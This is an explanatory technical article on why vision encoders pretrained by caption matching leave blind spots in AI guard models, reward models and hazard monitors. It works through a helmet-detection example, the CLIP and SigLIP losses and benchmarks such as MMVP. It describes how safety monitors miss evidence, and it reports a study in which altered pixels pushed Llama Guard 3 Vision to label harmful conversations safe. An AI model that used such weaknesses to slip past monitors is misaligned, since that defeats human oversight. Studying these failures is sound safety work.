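# How the pretraining of vision encoders creates blind spots in automated multimodal oversight

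## How an automated overseer turns an image into a verdict

An automated overseer is a system that inspects images or video and returns a verdict that people or other programs rely on. Most current overseers are vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and usually produce text. Companies use them to grade the output of other models, supply training signals, screen pictures for harmful content and watch for physical danger. In most of these models, a separate component called the vision encoder turns pixels into numbers before language processing starts. Developers typically train the encoder on captioned pictures from the web, well before anyone plans to use it for oversight. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and an encoder that learns from them may leave out the same things. Determining how many of an overseer's errors come from that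 training, and how many arise at later stages, requires evidence and an understanding of what each part of the system does.

### Four kinds of overseer

A judge is a VLM that scores or ranks other models' outputs. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o independently assign safety labels to a large set of images, some of which came from text-to-image models. They discarded the images on which the two models disagreed.

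A reward model is a judge whose scores train another model. The model in training produces several answers, the reward model gives each a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google used reward models built from human feedback in the reinforcement-learning phase of Gemma 3, a family of open models, but does not specify whether they took images as input. When a reward model does score images, any visual error it makes repeatedly becomes part of what the other model learns.

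A guard model classifies whether an image, prompt or response breaks a safety policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper from Google, presents a guard of the same name that screens photographs sent to a VLM and synthetic images produced by an image generator. The guard's default policies cover sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content.

A hazard monitor watches for physical danger. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a family of video anomaly detectors that scan footage for events such as fights, explosions and accidents. One of them, HolmesVAU, picks out the most abnormal-looking frames of a long video, and a small VLM then writes an explanation of the event.

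### From photograph to verdict

Suppose a construction firm points a camera at a scaffold and has a VLM check every frame for people working without a helmet. In one frame, a worker on the upper level isn't wearing one. Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and at least two guard models build on it.

The software first resizes the photograph to a square of 896 × 896 pixels. It then cuts the square into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, as described in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Resizing removes detail. If the original photograph measures 4,000 × 3,000 pixels and the worker's head spans 60 pixels each way, the head shrinks to about 13 × 18 pixels, little more than one patch. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, small objects can disappear during resizing. The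 report's remedy is to cut the image into several crops and resize each one separately, but operators can switch this off to save time.

Each patch enters the vision encoder as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each) and leaves it as an embedding, a vector that represents the patch's content. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on VLMs, a learned matrix first turns the raw numbers into a vector, and a stack of transformer layers then updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches. The vector for the worker's head can therefore include information about the scaffold around it.

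Gemma 3's encoder is a version of Google's SigLIP with about 417 million parameters. SigLIP's pretraining, its initial, general training on a very large dataset, consisted of matching images with their captions. For the successor model, *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a dataset of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. During pretraining, a detail such as a bare head matters only as far as it helps match an image with its text. Google then tuned Gemma's encoder on visual-assistant tasks and froze it. The developers computed the vectors for every training image in advance and trained the language model on them. No error signal from that training could reach the encoder, so the training could not add details that the vectors lacked.

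The connector fits the encoder's output to the language model's input. In Gemma 3 it averages each block of 4 × 4 patch vectors, which reduces 4,096 vectors to 256, and then uses a linear map to convert each averaged vector to the language model's input width. In the 4B model that width is 2,560 numbers, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each of the 256 vectors represents an area of 56 × 56 pixels, and the worker's head fills about a thirteenth of one such area. The average may still carry information about the head, mixed with whatever else the block contains.

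Other models build the connector differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from Alibaba that merges blocks of only 2 × 2 vectors using a small two-layer network. Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into the early layers of the language model, so the language model receives visual information from more than the encoder's final layer. In LLaVA, an early open VLM, the developers first trained the connector on image-caption pairs with the encoder and the language model frozen, so captions shaped the connector too.

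The language model receives the 256 image vectors together with the firm's written instructions and processes both in 34 layers. Google trained it on four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a mix of text and images to predict each next token while imitating another model's predictions. It was then trained further to follow instructions. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the image vectors and the text so far. When the text alone makes a word likely, this kind of training does little to make the model use the image.

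A verdict is then a matter of arithmetic. ShieldGemma 2 receives the text of a policy and the question whether the image violates it, and the score comes from the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No". With the formula's temperature setting at 1, it is

score = (P(Yes) + α) / (P(Yes) + P(No) + 2α)

where α is a constant that pulls uncertain scores towards one half. If the scaffold monitor used the same rule with α at zero, and the model gave "Yes, someone has no helmet" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.6, the score would be 0.33. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 the frame passes. With a threshold of 0.3 it triggers an alarm, and so will a good many harmless frames.

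Other guards output the verdict as text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, a list of the violated categories. LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) returns a rating, a category and a written rationale.

A much simpler design omits the connector and the generative language model. CLIP, the OpenAI model whose training method SigLIP modifies, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, each of which produces a single vector. The overseer computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Wang and colleagues used CLIP this way to find safety-relevant pictures in a pool of more than 200 million. They had language models write over 8,480 descriptions of risky scenes and kept an image if its similarity to at least one description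 was above 0.3.

For the scaffold, the firm would compare the frame with the sentences "a worker on a scaffold with a helmet" and "a worker on a scaffold without a helmet", and take the closer one as the verdict. By then the encoder has reduced the whole frame to one vector, so no later component can re-examine the region around the head. If the image vector is almost equally close to both sentences, the verdict depends on differences unrelated to helmets.

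### Three ways to miss a missing helmet

Suppose the VLM monitor answers "No" and misses the bareheaded worker. In a representation failure, the encoder never captured the needed visual evidence, so its output vectors are practically the same as they would be if the worker wore a helmet. The head may have been too small after resizing, or the pretraining objective may not have required the encoder to represent headgear. Later components of the monitor cannot recover the difference.

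In a utilisation failure, the encoder records the worker's bare head but the model still answers wrongly. For instance, the language model may have learned from text that scaffold workers wear helmets, and that expectation may outweigh the image vectors. If the connector averages the evidence away, that is also a utilisation failure, because the encoder recorded the evidence even though the language model never received it.

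In a scoring failure, the explanation mentions the error but the score does not change. The monitor might write that one man on the upper level has no helmet and then rate the site as compliant. Helff and colleagues observed something similar in LLaVA-OneVision, the VLM from which they made LlavaGuard. Before safety training, it identified the content of images well, but the written policy hardly affected its assessments, and its ratings did not adjust when the researchers changed the policy. After training, the 7B version caught 91% of unsafe images, up from 29%. Unless the training also changed the encoder, the encoder had probably already recorded much of what the model missed before training.

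The construction firm gets the same "No" in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. A better encoder won't help if the language model ignores good vectors, and retraining the language model can't recover a head that the encoder failed to represent. Telling the cases apart requires access to the model's internals. A researcher could collect pairs of frames that differ only in the helmet and train a probe, a small classifier, on the encoder's vectors. If the probe separates the two versions but the probability of "Yes" barely changes, the fault lies after the encoder. If the probe fails, a representation failure is more likely, though the probe may also be too simple or have had too few examples. A scoring failure shows up only if the monitor writes out an explanation. Outsiders cannot train a probe on closed systems such as OpenAI's moderation model.

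Correct verdicts are also ambiguous, because an overseer can reach them without using the image. Chi and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of images in 100 harmful conversations to push Llama Guard 3 Vision towards "safe". The share of harmful cases that the guard judged safe rose from 21% to 70% when it classified the user's prompt, but only from 6% to 22% when it classified the assistant's response. The researchers conclude that the guard relies mainly on the response's text when it classifies responses. This makes it harder to fool with an altered image, but it also means that a good score on response classification is weak evidence that the guard uses the image.

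### Which encoders guard models use

Papers on guard models often name only the base model, the general-purpose VLM that the developers trained further, so readers have to identify the encoder from the base model. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists both. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the encoders for the base models of Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama Guard 4 as a pruned version of Llama 4 Scout.

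| Guard model | Year | Base model | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Vision transformer with CLIP pretraining |
| LlavaGuard (7B) | 2024 | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | SigLIP |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3 4B | SigLIP |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | Inherited from Llama 4 Scout |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | Gemma 3 4B | SigLIP |
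| SafeAtlas Guard (8B) | 2026 | Qwen3-VL 8B | SigLIP 2, with further training |

ShieldGemma 2 and the Nemotron guard start from the same encoder. A platform that runs both for a second opinion may find that they miss the same things, because their language models work from nearly the same visual information. SafeAtlas Guard's encoder has changed more from its starting weights. Alibaba began with the published SigLIP 2 weights, in the size that *Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies as SO-400M, and continued training them. Wang and colleagues then updated all the model's parameters again for safety work.

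SigLIP is also popular outside guards, partly because it performs well. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders for VLMs by average score, and variants of SigLIP 2 take the first nine places.

A separately pretrained encoder is common in 2026 but not universal. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12B model that has no vision encoder. Instead, a single matrix of 35 million parameters maps raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model. Google trained the 12B model from scratch in this form, while the other Gemma 4 sizes keep frozen encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, list other encoder-free models, including NEO and Mono-InternVL. They also list NaViL, whose developers attach an untrained encoder to a language model and train the two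 together.

Dropping the encoder removes the caption-matching stage, but the model still learns by predicting text, and its predictions can improve without using the image. Ge and colleagues tested this by replacing the image with a plain grey one and measuring how much the prediction error rose. In one of their own small encoder-free models, the error on text that accompanied document images fell by 0.83 nats (a unit of prediction error) over the course of training, but the grey image never raised it by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement came from better modelling of language. Larger public encoder-free models use the image more. Ge and colleagues also shuffled the patches of each document image, which destroys the order of the words on the page. This raised the error by 0.53 to 0.76 nats in Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 in recent models with an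 encoder and 0.04 to 0.07 in their own models.

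## What contrastive pretraining rewards and what it lets an encoder drop

Most of the guard models listed above start from an encoder pretrained with CLIP or SigLIP. Both methods use a contrastive objective, which pulls an image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch, the group of examples processed together before each update. The encoder therefore only has to record what separates an image's caption from the others in its batch, which can be little, as the formulas show.

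### The CLIP loss, term by term

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, the image encoder produces one vector for each of N images, and the text encoder produces one for each of their N captions. The software scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of an image vector and a caption vector is their cosine similarity. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, the image-to-text loss for image i is

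L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j) / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. When that probability is 1 the loss is 0, and the loss grows as the probability falls. Researchers call a loss of this form InfoNCE. CLIP also has a text-to-image loss, which works the same way with one caption and N candidate images. The total loss is the average of the two across the batch, which is why the paper describes it as symmetric.

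The temperature τ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects a caption's probability. A caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as probable at τ = 0.01. OpenAI used a batch size of 32,768 and let training adjust the temperature, starting from 0.07, with a lower limit of 0.01. Two of the released models finished at that limit, according to *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024).

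OpenAI chose this task partly because it is easy. An earlier version of the model had to predict the words of each caption and learned much more slowly.

### SigLIP's pairwise loss

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the competition among captions with a separate yes-or-no classification of every pair. For image i and caption j the loss is

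L(i, j) = log [ 1 + exp(−z · (t · s(i, j) + b)) ]

where z is 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they do not. The multiplier t does the work of 1/τ, and b is a bias. The total loss adds up all N × N pairs and divides by N. Training adjusts t and b, starting from 10 and −10. Almost all the pairs in a batch are mismatches, so the negative bias makes "no match" the model's initial answer.

In CLIP's loss, only a caption's lead over the other captions matters, because the probabilities must add up to 1. SigLIP's loss depends on each similarity separately. No term needs the whole batch at once, so computing the loss takes less memory, which let Zhai and colleagues train one variant with a batch of a million pairs. SigLIP's loss did better than CLIP's at batch sizes below about 16,000 pairs. Above that the gap closed, and performance with either loss largely levelled off at around 32,000. They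 measured performance by ImageNet classification (naming the main object in a photograph) and by matching images with captions. Neither test depends much on small details, so larger batches could still add detail to the vectors despite the plateau.

### The missing helmet in a batch of captions

Take the photograph of the bareheaded worker and a batch of four captions. One is its own, "a worker on a scaffold without a helmet". The others describe a dog on a beach, a bowl of soup and a wedding. Suppose the encoder recognises scaffolds but records nothing about headgear, and that the similarity is 1 for the right caption and 0 for the rest. With τ = 0.1, the image-to-text loss is

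log(1 + 3 × exp(−10)) ≈ 0.00014

which leaves almost nothing to improve. Now replace the soup with "a worker on a scaffold with a helmet". The encoder gives this caption a similarity of 1 as well, so the right caption's probability drops to one half and the loss rises to log 2, or about 0.69. The force with which training pushes a wrong caption away is proportional to the probability that the model gives it. For the soup that was about 0.00005, and for the helmet caption it is 0.5. Only now does training have a reason to make the encoder record the helmet.

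SigLIP's loss can penalise the same confusion more heavily. With illustrative values of t = 20 and b = −10, the four original pairs contribute a total of 0.0002 to the loss, while the helmet caption alone adds 10 because the model assigns a high probability to its being a match.

But such a caption has to be in the same batch as the photograph. Suppose one caption in a million describes the same scene with a helmet. A random batch of 32,768 would then contain 0.03 of them on average, or one in about every thirty batches. OpenAI passed over its dataset 32 times, so the photograph would be compared with about one caption that makes the helmet matter in all of pretraining. The rate would be much higher for a brown dog as against a black one, and lower for many industrial hazards. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes more generally that training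 batches rarely include captions this close to the right one.

A full-sized batch is harder than one with four captions. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 over each of the 32,767 wrong captions still leaves a loss of 0.91, so the encoder must keep learning. A lead of 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.00007. To reach that lead, an encoder may need to distinguish scaffolds from cranes and ladders, and perhaps one kind of building site from another, but it still doesn't need to represent the helmet.

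### Why a low loss does not prevent feature suppression

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formalised this kind of reasoning in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They studied contrastive training on images alone, where a second, randomly altered copy of the same image takes the place of the matching caption. They model an image as a set of independent features, such as colour, shape and texture. They say an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its output vectors is the same whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if different values always produce separate sets of vectors.

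Their central result is that, for any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. As the number of non-matching examples grows without limit, the loss splits into two parts. One falls as matching pairs move closer together, and the other falls as the vectors of different images spread out over the unit sphere. If colour varies evenly over such a sphere, an encoder that outputs only colour minimises both parts. The same is true of shape, so neither encoder can lower its loss by adding the feature it lacks.

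The proof shows that an encoder can omit a feature and still minimize the loss. An encoder that keeps every feature reaches the same minimum, so the proof doesn't show that any particular encoder omits any particular feature. Which encoder training produces depends on the network, the data and the order in which features become useful. The proof also assumes independent, evenly distributed features and unlimited wrong examples, but in real photographs scaffolds and helmets tend to occur together, and batches are finite. For captioned data, *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) proves a related theorem about the text encoder. Under its assumptions, the loss cannot rule out a text encoder that fails to register when two words in a caption swap places.

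To see which features real training keeps, Robinson and colleagues generated small pictures with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and trained 33 encoders with different settings. The encoders with a lower loss were better at colour, the easiest feature, and worse at shape and texture. On a second dataset, with handwritten digits pasted over photographs of objects, encoders with a lower loss were likewise better at identifying the digits and worse at identifying the objects.

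They then made the task harder, either by lowering the temperature or by choosing wrong examples that resembled the right one. The encoder represented shape and texture better but colour worse. A further proposition explains this trade-off: if all the examples in a comparison share a feature, that feature can't help tell them apart, and any encoder that minimises the loss on such comparisons suppresses it. A developer who filled every batch with scaffold scenes that differed only in headgear could therefore end up with an encoder that represents the helmets but not the scaffold. Batches of more varied scenes should reduce that risk.

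Their own remedy, implicit feature modification, shifts the vectors at each step to weaken whatever currently separates the right example from the wrong ones, then trains the encoder on both the shifted and the original versions. This reduced suppression without the trade-off and improved results on ordinary photographs and medical images.

### Planted shortcuts in captioned photographs

Robinson and colleagues' experiments contained no captions. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with image-caption pairs. They planted a shortcut, a feature that is easy to learn and good enough for the training task but fails when conditions change. They gave each photograph a number, pasted that number in handwritten digits across the top of the picture, and added the same digits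 to the end of the caption. Nothing else changed, so the picture and caption could still be matched without the digits. They used two standard datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, which have five captions per photograph, to fine-tune CLIP and to train VSE++, a smaller and older model, from scratch.

With digits on the test images too, both models matched images and captions perfectly. Without the digits, VSE++ scored almost zero, and CLIP did worse than before the fine-tuning. When the digits appeared only in the images or only in the captions, CLIP's scores did not fall and VSE++'s fell at most slightly, so the added digits alone did not cause the damage. The damage also grew with the number of different digit codes. A code that was the same on every image, and so useless for telling them apart, did not harm CLIP.

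Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies, implicit feature modification and latent target decoding. Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which the model must use the caption's vector to reconstruct the vector that a separate language model assigns to the same caption. A text encoder that keeps only the digits fails at this task. The table gives the percentage of test photographs, without digits, for which the model ranked a correct caption first. Each remedy had its own comparison runs, whose results differ from the figures in the first two columns by less than one point.

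| Model and dataset | Trained without digits | Trained with digits | With digits and latent target decoding | With digits and implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Implicit feature modification helped the pretrained CLIP more than latent target decoding did, but made no difference to VSE++, which was trained from scratch. This may be because the method weakens the feature a model is using so that it relies on others, and VSE++ had not yet learned any others. No combination came close to the scores from training without digits.

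The digits are an extreme case because they uniquely identify every pair, which nothing in ordinary captions does. Written words inside pictures come closest, and a later section covers them. The scores also measure how well two encoders agree, so a model may fail to match a picture with its caption even when the image vector still describes the picture. Bleeker and colleagues prove a theorem that goes further than Robinson and colleagues' result. They argue that when an image has several captions, contrastive training will keep only the minimum needed for a given caption and lose what is specific to the others. But they acknowledge that the loss has no term penalising extra information, so the theorem depends on the assumption that encoders discard information that matching doesn't require.

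### The bag-of-words result

With ordinary captions, an encoder can often ignore how the words fit together. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a test of more than 50,000 cases in which a model chooses between a correct caption and a rearranged one. In the attribute part, one caption might mention a crouched cat and an open door, while the other swaps the two adjectives. CLIP picked the right caption in 62% of these cases, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 63% in the relations part, which includes pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP, another model of the period, gave the caption with the grass eating the horse a probability of 81%.

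CLIP's choices looked much like those of a system that treats text as a bag of words, keeping track of which words appear but not their order. Not every model shared this weakness. BLIP reached 88% on attributes, and X-VLM came close. X-VLM adds a component that processes image and text together instead of comparing two finished vectors.

To find out why nobody had noticed earlier, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took two standard retrieval tests, in which a model finds the right caption for an image among thousands, and shuffled the words of all the captions. Most models did only slightly worse. Cutting the images into nine pieces and rearranging them also made only a small difference. CLIP's loss also trains for retrieval, so a model can reach a low loss without learning which adjective belongs to which noun. They conclude that contrastive training does little to make models learn this.

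If that is right, training on harder captions should help. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on MS-COCO, with similar photographs and word-swapped captions added to each batch. It scored 81% on relations, up from CLIP's 63%, and 71% on attributes, up from 62%. On the part of ARO that tests word order in MS-COCO captions, where guessing gives 20%, the score rose from 46% to 86%. That gain probably overstates what the model learned, because the wrong captions in training resembled the wrong captions in the test. The attribute score is closer to what an overseer needs, and it rose by only nine points.

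### Missing from the image vector, or only from the comparison

On a site with several workers, a monitor has to match the bare head to the right person, which researchers call binding. If CLIP's image vector contains "helmet", "bare head", "upper level" and "ground" but not which goes with which, the firm needs a better encoder. If the vector does contain these pairings and only the comparison with text misses them, the firm can keep the encoder it has.

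Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used computer-generated scenes to distinguish between the two possibilities. Given a picture of, for example, a red cube and a blue sphere, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It scored between 50% and 56% on three datasets, which is close to chance. They then trained linear probes on the image vectors to name the colour of a given object. On one dataset with eight possible colours, the probes were right 96% of the time, including on combinations absent from their training data. Probes on the text vectors reached 100%.

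The probes could also detect whether a picture of many green spheres and red cubes contained a single red sphere. Listing the colours and shapes present does not reveal the red sphere, because "red" and "sphere" are already on the list. A probe on CLIP's image vectors stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while matching the pictures with captions remained at chance.

Koishigarina and colleagues repaired much of the matching without changing either encoder. They multiplied every text vector by a single learned matrix, trained on captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy on the same two-caption task rose from 58% to 95%. The gain was smaller on real photographs. With a matrix trained on MS-COCO, the ARO attribute score rose from 63% to 69%, close to NegCLIP's 71%, and the score for word order in MS-COCO captions rose from 48% to 81%. A single matrix cannot add information to a vector, so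 the text vectors must already have contained much of the word order that CLIP appeared not to use.

This is good evidence that the bag-of-words result came largely from the comparison, but it has limits. When the researchers added more objects to the scenes, the probes' accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%, and a building site has more objects than a picture of two blocks. They also did not study negation, which a caption like "without a helmet" requires. Part of a high probe score doesn't depend on training, because almost any network preserves some information about a picture. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, ran probes for whole objects on an image encoder with random weights and got 71%, against 96% for CLIP.

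One study suggests that the image encoder contributes to these blind spots. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) found individual neurons in CLIP's encoder that respond to several unrelated features, such as circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that shared more neurons tended to be harder to tell apart in the final vectors, though the paper describes the correlation as weak, and it comes from 500 pictures of simple shapes.

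CLIP's image and text vectors can both record which colour belongs to which shape and still fail to agree, apparently because CLIP stores each combination in its own way and the two encoders have no common rule for combinations they have rarely seen. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. They could subtract the vector for a red cube, add the vector for a blue one, and get a vector that behaved like the one for the altered scene. But the object vectors follow no simple rule. A small network trained to predict CLIP's image vectors from lists of colours and shapes got most individual colours and shapes right for new objects, but got the combinations right less than 20% of the time.

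In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue, more pessimistically, that no model that compares one image vector with one text vector by cosine similarity can both represent what is in a picture and bind attributes correctly. They first show that the ideal vector for two objects is a blend of the vectors for each. This step requires the right descriptions to score as high as possible, although a working model only needs them to score higher than the wrong ones. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch with a contrastive loss and cosine similarity, and these did learn to bind. With 125,000 possible objects, raising the share that appeared in training from 30% to 40% took accuracy on unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. The scenes were synthetic, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general impossibility and suggests that the contrastive loss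 can teach binding when the data contain enough combinations.

Kang and colleagues compare every patch of the image with every word of the text, then use a small network to turn the resulting grid of similarities into a score. This remedy doesn't depend on their proof, and it improved results on a wide range of tests.

A VLM with a language model also works from patch vectors and never uses CLIP's text encoder, so the mismatch between CLIP's image and text encoders does not affect it directly. It may still use the image vectors poorly. Koishigarina and colleagues took their search task from an earlier study of such models, in which LLaVA-1.5 performed poorly with its own CLIP encoder.

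## Image pairs that contrastive encoders confuse

A contrastive loss lets an encoder give two visibly different photographs nearly the same vector if their captions would not mention the difference. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for such pairs, built a test from them and argued that VLMs inherit CLIP's blind spots. Newer models do far better than the 2023 models they tested, but researchers still use the test and debate the argument.

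### CLIP-blind pairs and the MMVP benchmark

Two images may have similar CLIP vectors simply because they look alike, so Tong and colleagues needed a second measure of visual difference. They used DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder trained on images without captions. They ran CLIP and DINOv2 on two image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. They call these CLIP-blind pairs. The name is a little strong, because a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and the remaining difference between the vectors may still contain the detail that distinguishes the images.

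The MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) benchmark contains 300 simple questions about differences found by inspecting 150 image pairs by hand, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The model sees one picture at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing between two options gives 25%. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures scores zero, even though it is right half the time. This rule suits oversight because a helmet monitor that answered "everyone has a helmet" for every frame would be right on half of a balanced test set but would never raise an alarm.

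OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right in late 2023, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Of the VLMs tested, only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing. Four volunteers averaged 95.7% on individual questions, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right, which would be their score if every mistake fell in a different pair.

Tong and colleagues also swapped the order of the answer options, which changed GPT-4V's score to 40.3%, and relabelled them, which changed it to 37.3%. They take this stability as evidence that the fault lies in vision and not in the language model. The controls rule out a bias towards the first option, but not towards a particular answer. For example, a language model biased towards describing butterflies' wings as open would choose "open" wherever it appeared in the list. That would be a utilisation failure, which an MMVP score can't distinguish from a representation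 failure.

### Nine visual patterns and ten encoders

To find what the pairs had in common, the researchers gave the text of the questions to GPT-4, which grouped them into nine patterns. They then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, for CLIP-type models, which have no language model to answer questions. Each pattern has 15 pairs of pictures with short descriptions, and the model must match both pictures in a pair to the right descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pairs that OpenAI's original encoder matched at its standard resolution, and the highest score among ten encoders.

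| Visual pattern | What the questions concern | OpenAI ViT-L-14 | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way something faces or moves | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether a certain element is there | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | For example, whether the ground is wet | 20.0 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects or features there are | 20.0 | 40.0 |
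| Positional and relational context | Where things are relative to each other | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Colour and appearance | The colour of an object | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | An object's physical attributes | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Text | Words or symbols in the picture | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the camera was | 13.3 | 53.3 |

The missing helmet falls under the presence of specific features, where even the best encoder did hardly better than guessing.

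The ten encoders differ in size, training data and training method. The fourth column gives each encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet classification.

| Encoder | Image width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | MMVP-VLM average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 224 | 428 | 75.5 | 19.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 336 | 428 | 76.6 | 20.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | 224 | 877 | 82.0 | 37.8 |
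| SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | 384 | 878 | 83.1 | 37.0 |
| DFN ViT-H-14 | 224 | 986 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| DFN ViT-H-14 | 378 | 987 | 84.4 | 34.8 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L-14 | 224 | 428 | 79.2 | 23.7 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H-14 | 224 | 986 | 80.6 | 25.2 |
| EVA01 ViT-g-14 | 224 | 1,136 | 78.5 | 23.0 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE-14+ | 224 | 5,045 | 82.0 | 33.3 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more data helped only with colour and state, and left the other seven patterns unsolved. Their results support the claim about the seven, since no encoder got much more than half the pairs right on any of them. The claim that only colour and state improved is less well supported, because the best score on viewpoint, one of the seven, is 40 points above that of OpenAI's encoder, a much larger rise than for colour. The choice of encoder also mattered more than size. EVA02 has over five times as many parameters as SigLIP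 and did worse. Higher resolution did not help, and the encoder with the best ImageNet accuracy came only fourth.

Score differences on a single pattern are weak evidence, because each pattern has only 15 pairs and one pair changes the score by 6.7 percentage points. A score of 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 52%. Noise from the small sample may explain why OpenAI's encoder fell from 53.3% to 20.0% on colour when the resolution increased.

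Different training data can improve the average score without a larger network. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) describes a version of CLIP ViT-L-14 trained on edited images and long captions. This version scored 30.4% on MMVP-VLM, up from 18.5%. Its largest gain, 33 points, was in the state and condition category.

### What a correlation over nine patterns can show

If VLMs inherit CLIP's weaknesses, they should do badly on the same patterns. Tong and colleagues sorted the MMVP questions into nine patterns and compared each VLM's scores on them with CLIP's. The Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship, was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, two open models with CLIP-type encoders. It was 0.79 for Google's Bard, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4V.

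Nine points are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5, from 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP and from −0.45 to 0.81 for GPT-4V. The data therefore can't establish that GPT-4V differs from the open models. Colour and state, the two patterns that CLIP-type encoders do best on, may also account for much of the correlation.

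Even a precise correlation would not establish the cause. Orientation may be harder to learn than colour for any encoder and training objective, in which case VLMs with unrelated encoders would have similar strengths and weaknesses. Bard's and Gemini's performance correlates with CLIP's about as strongly as InstructBLIP's does. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that closed models suffer from CLIP's limitations too, but the same correlation would appear if some visual features were harder for every model. A stronger test would hold the language model and its training data fixed, change only the encoder, and check whether the pattern of errors changes.

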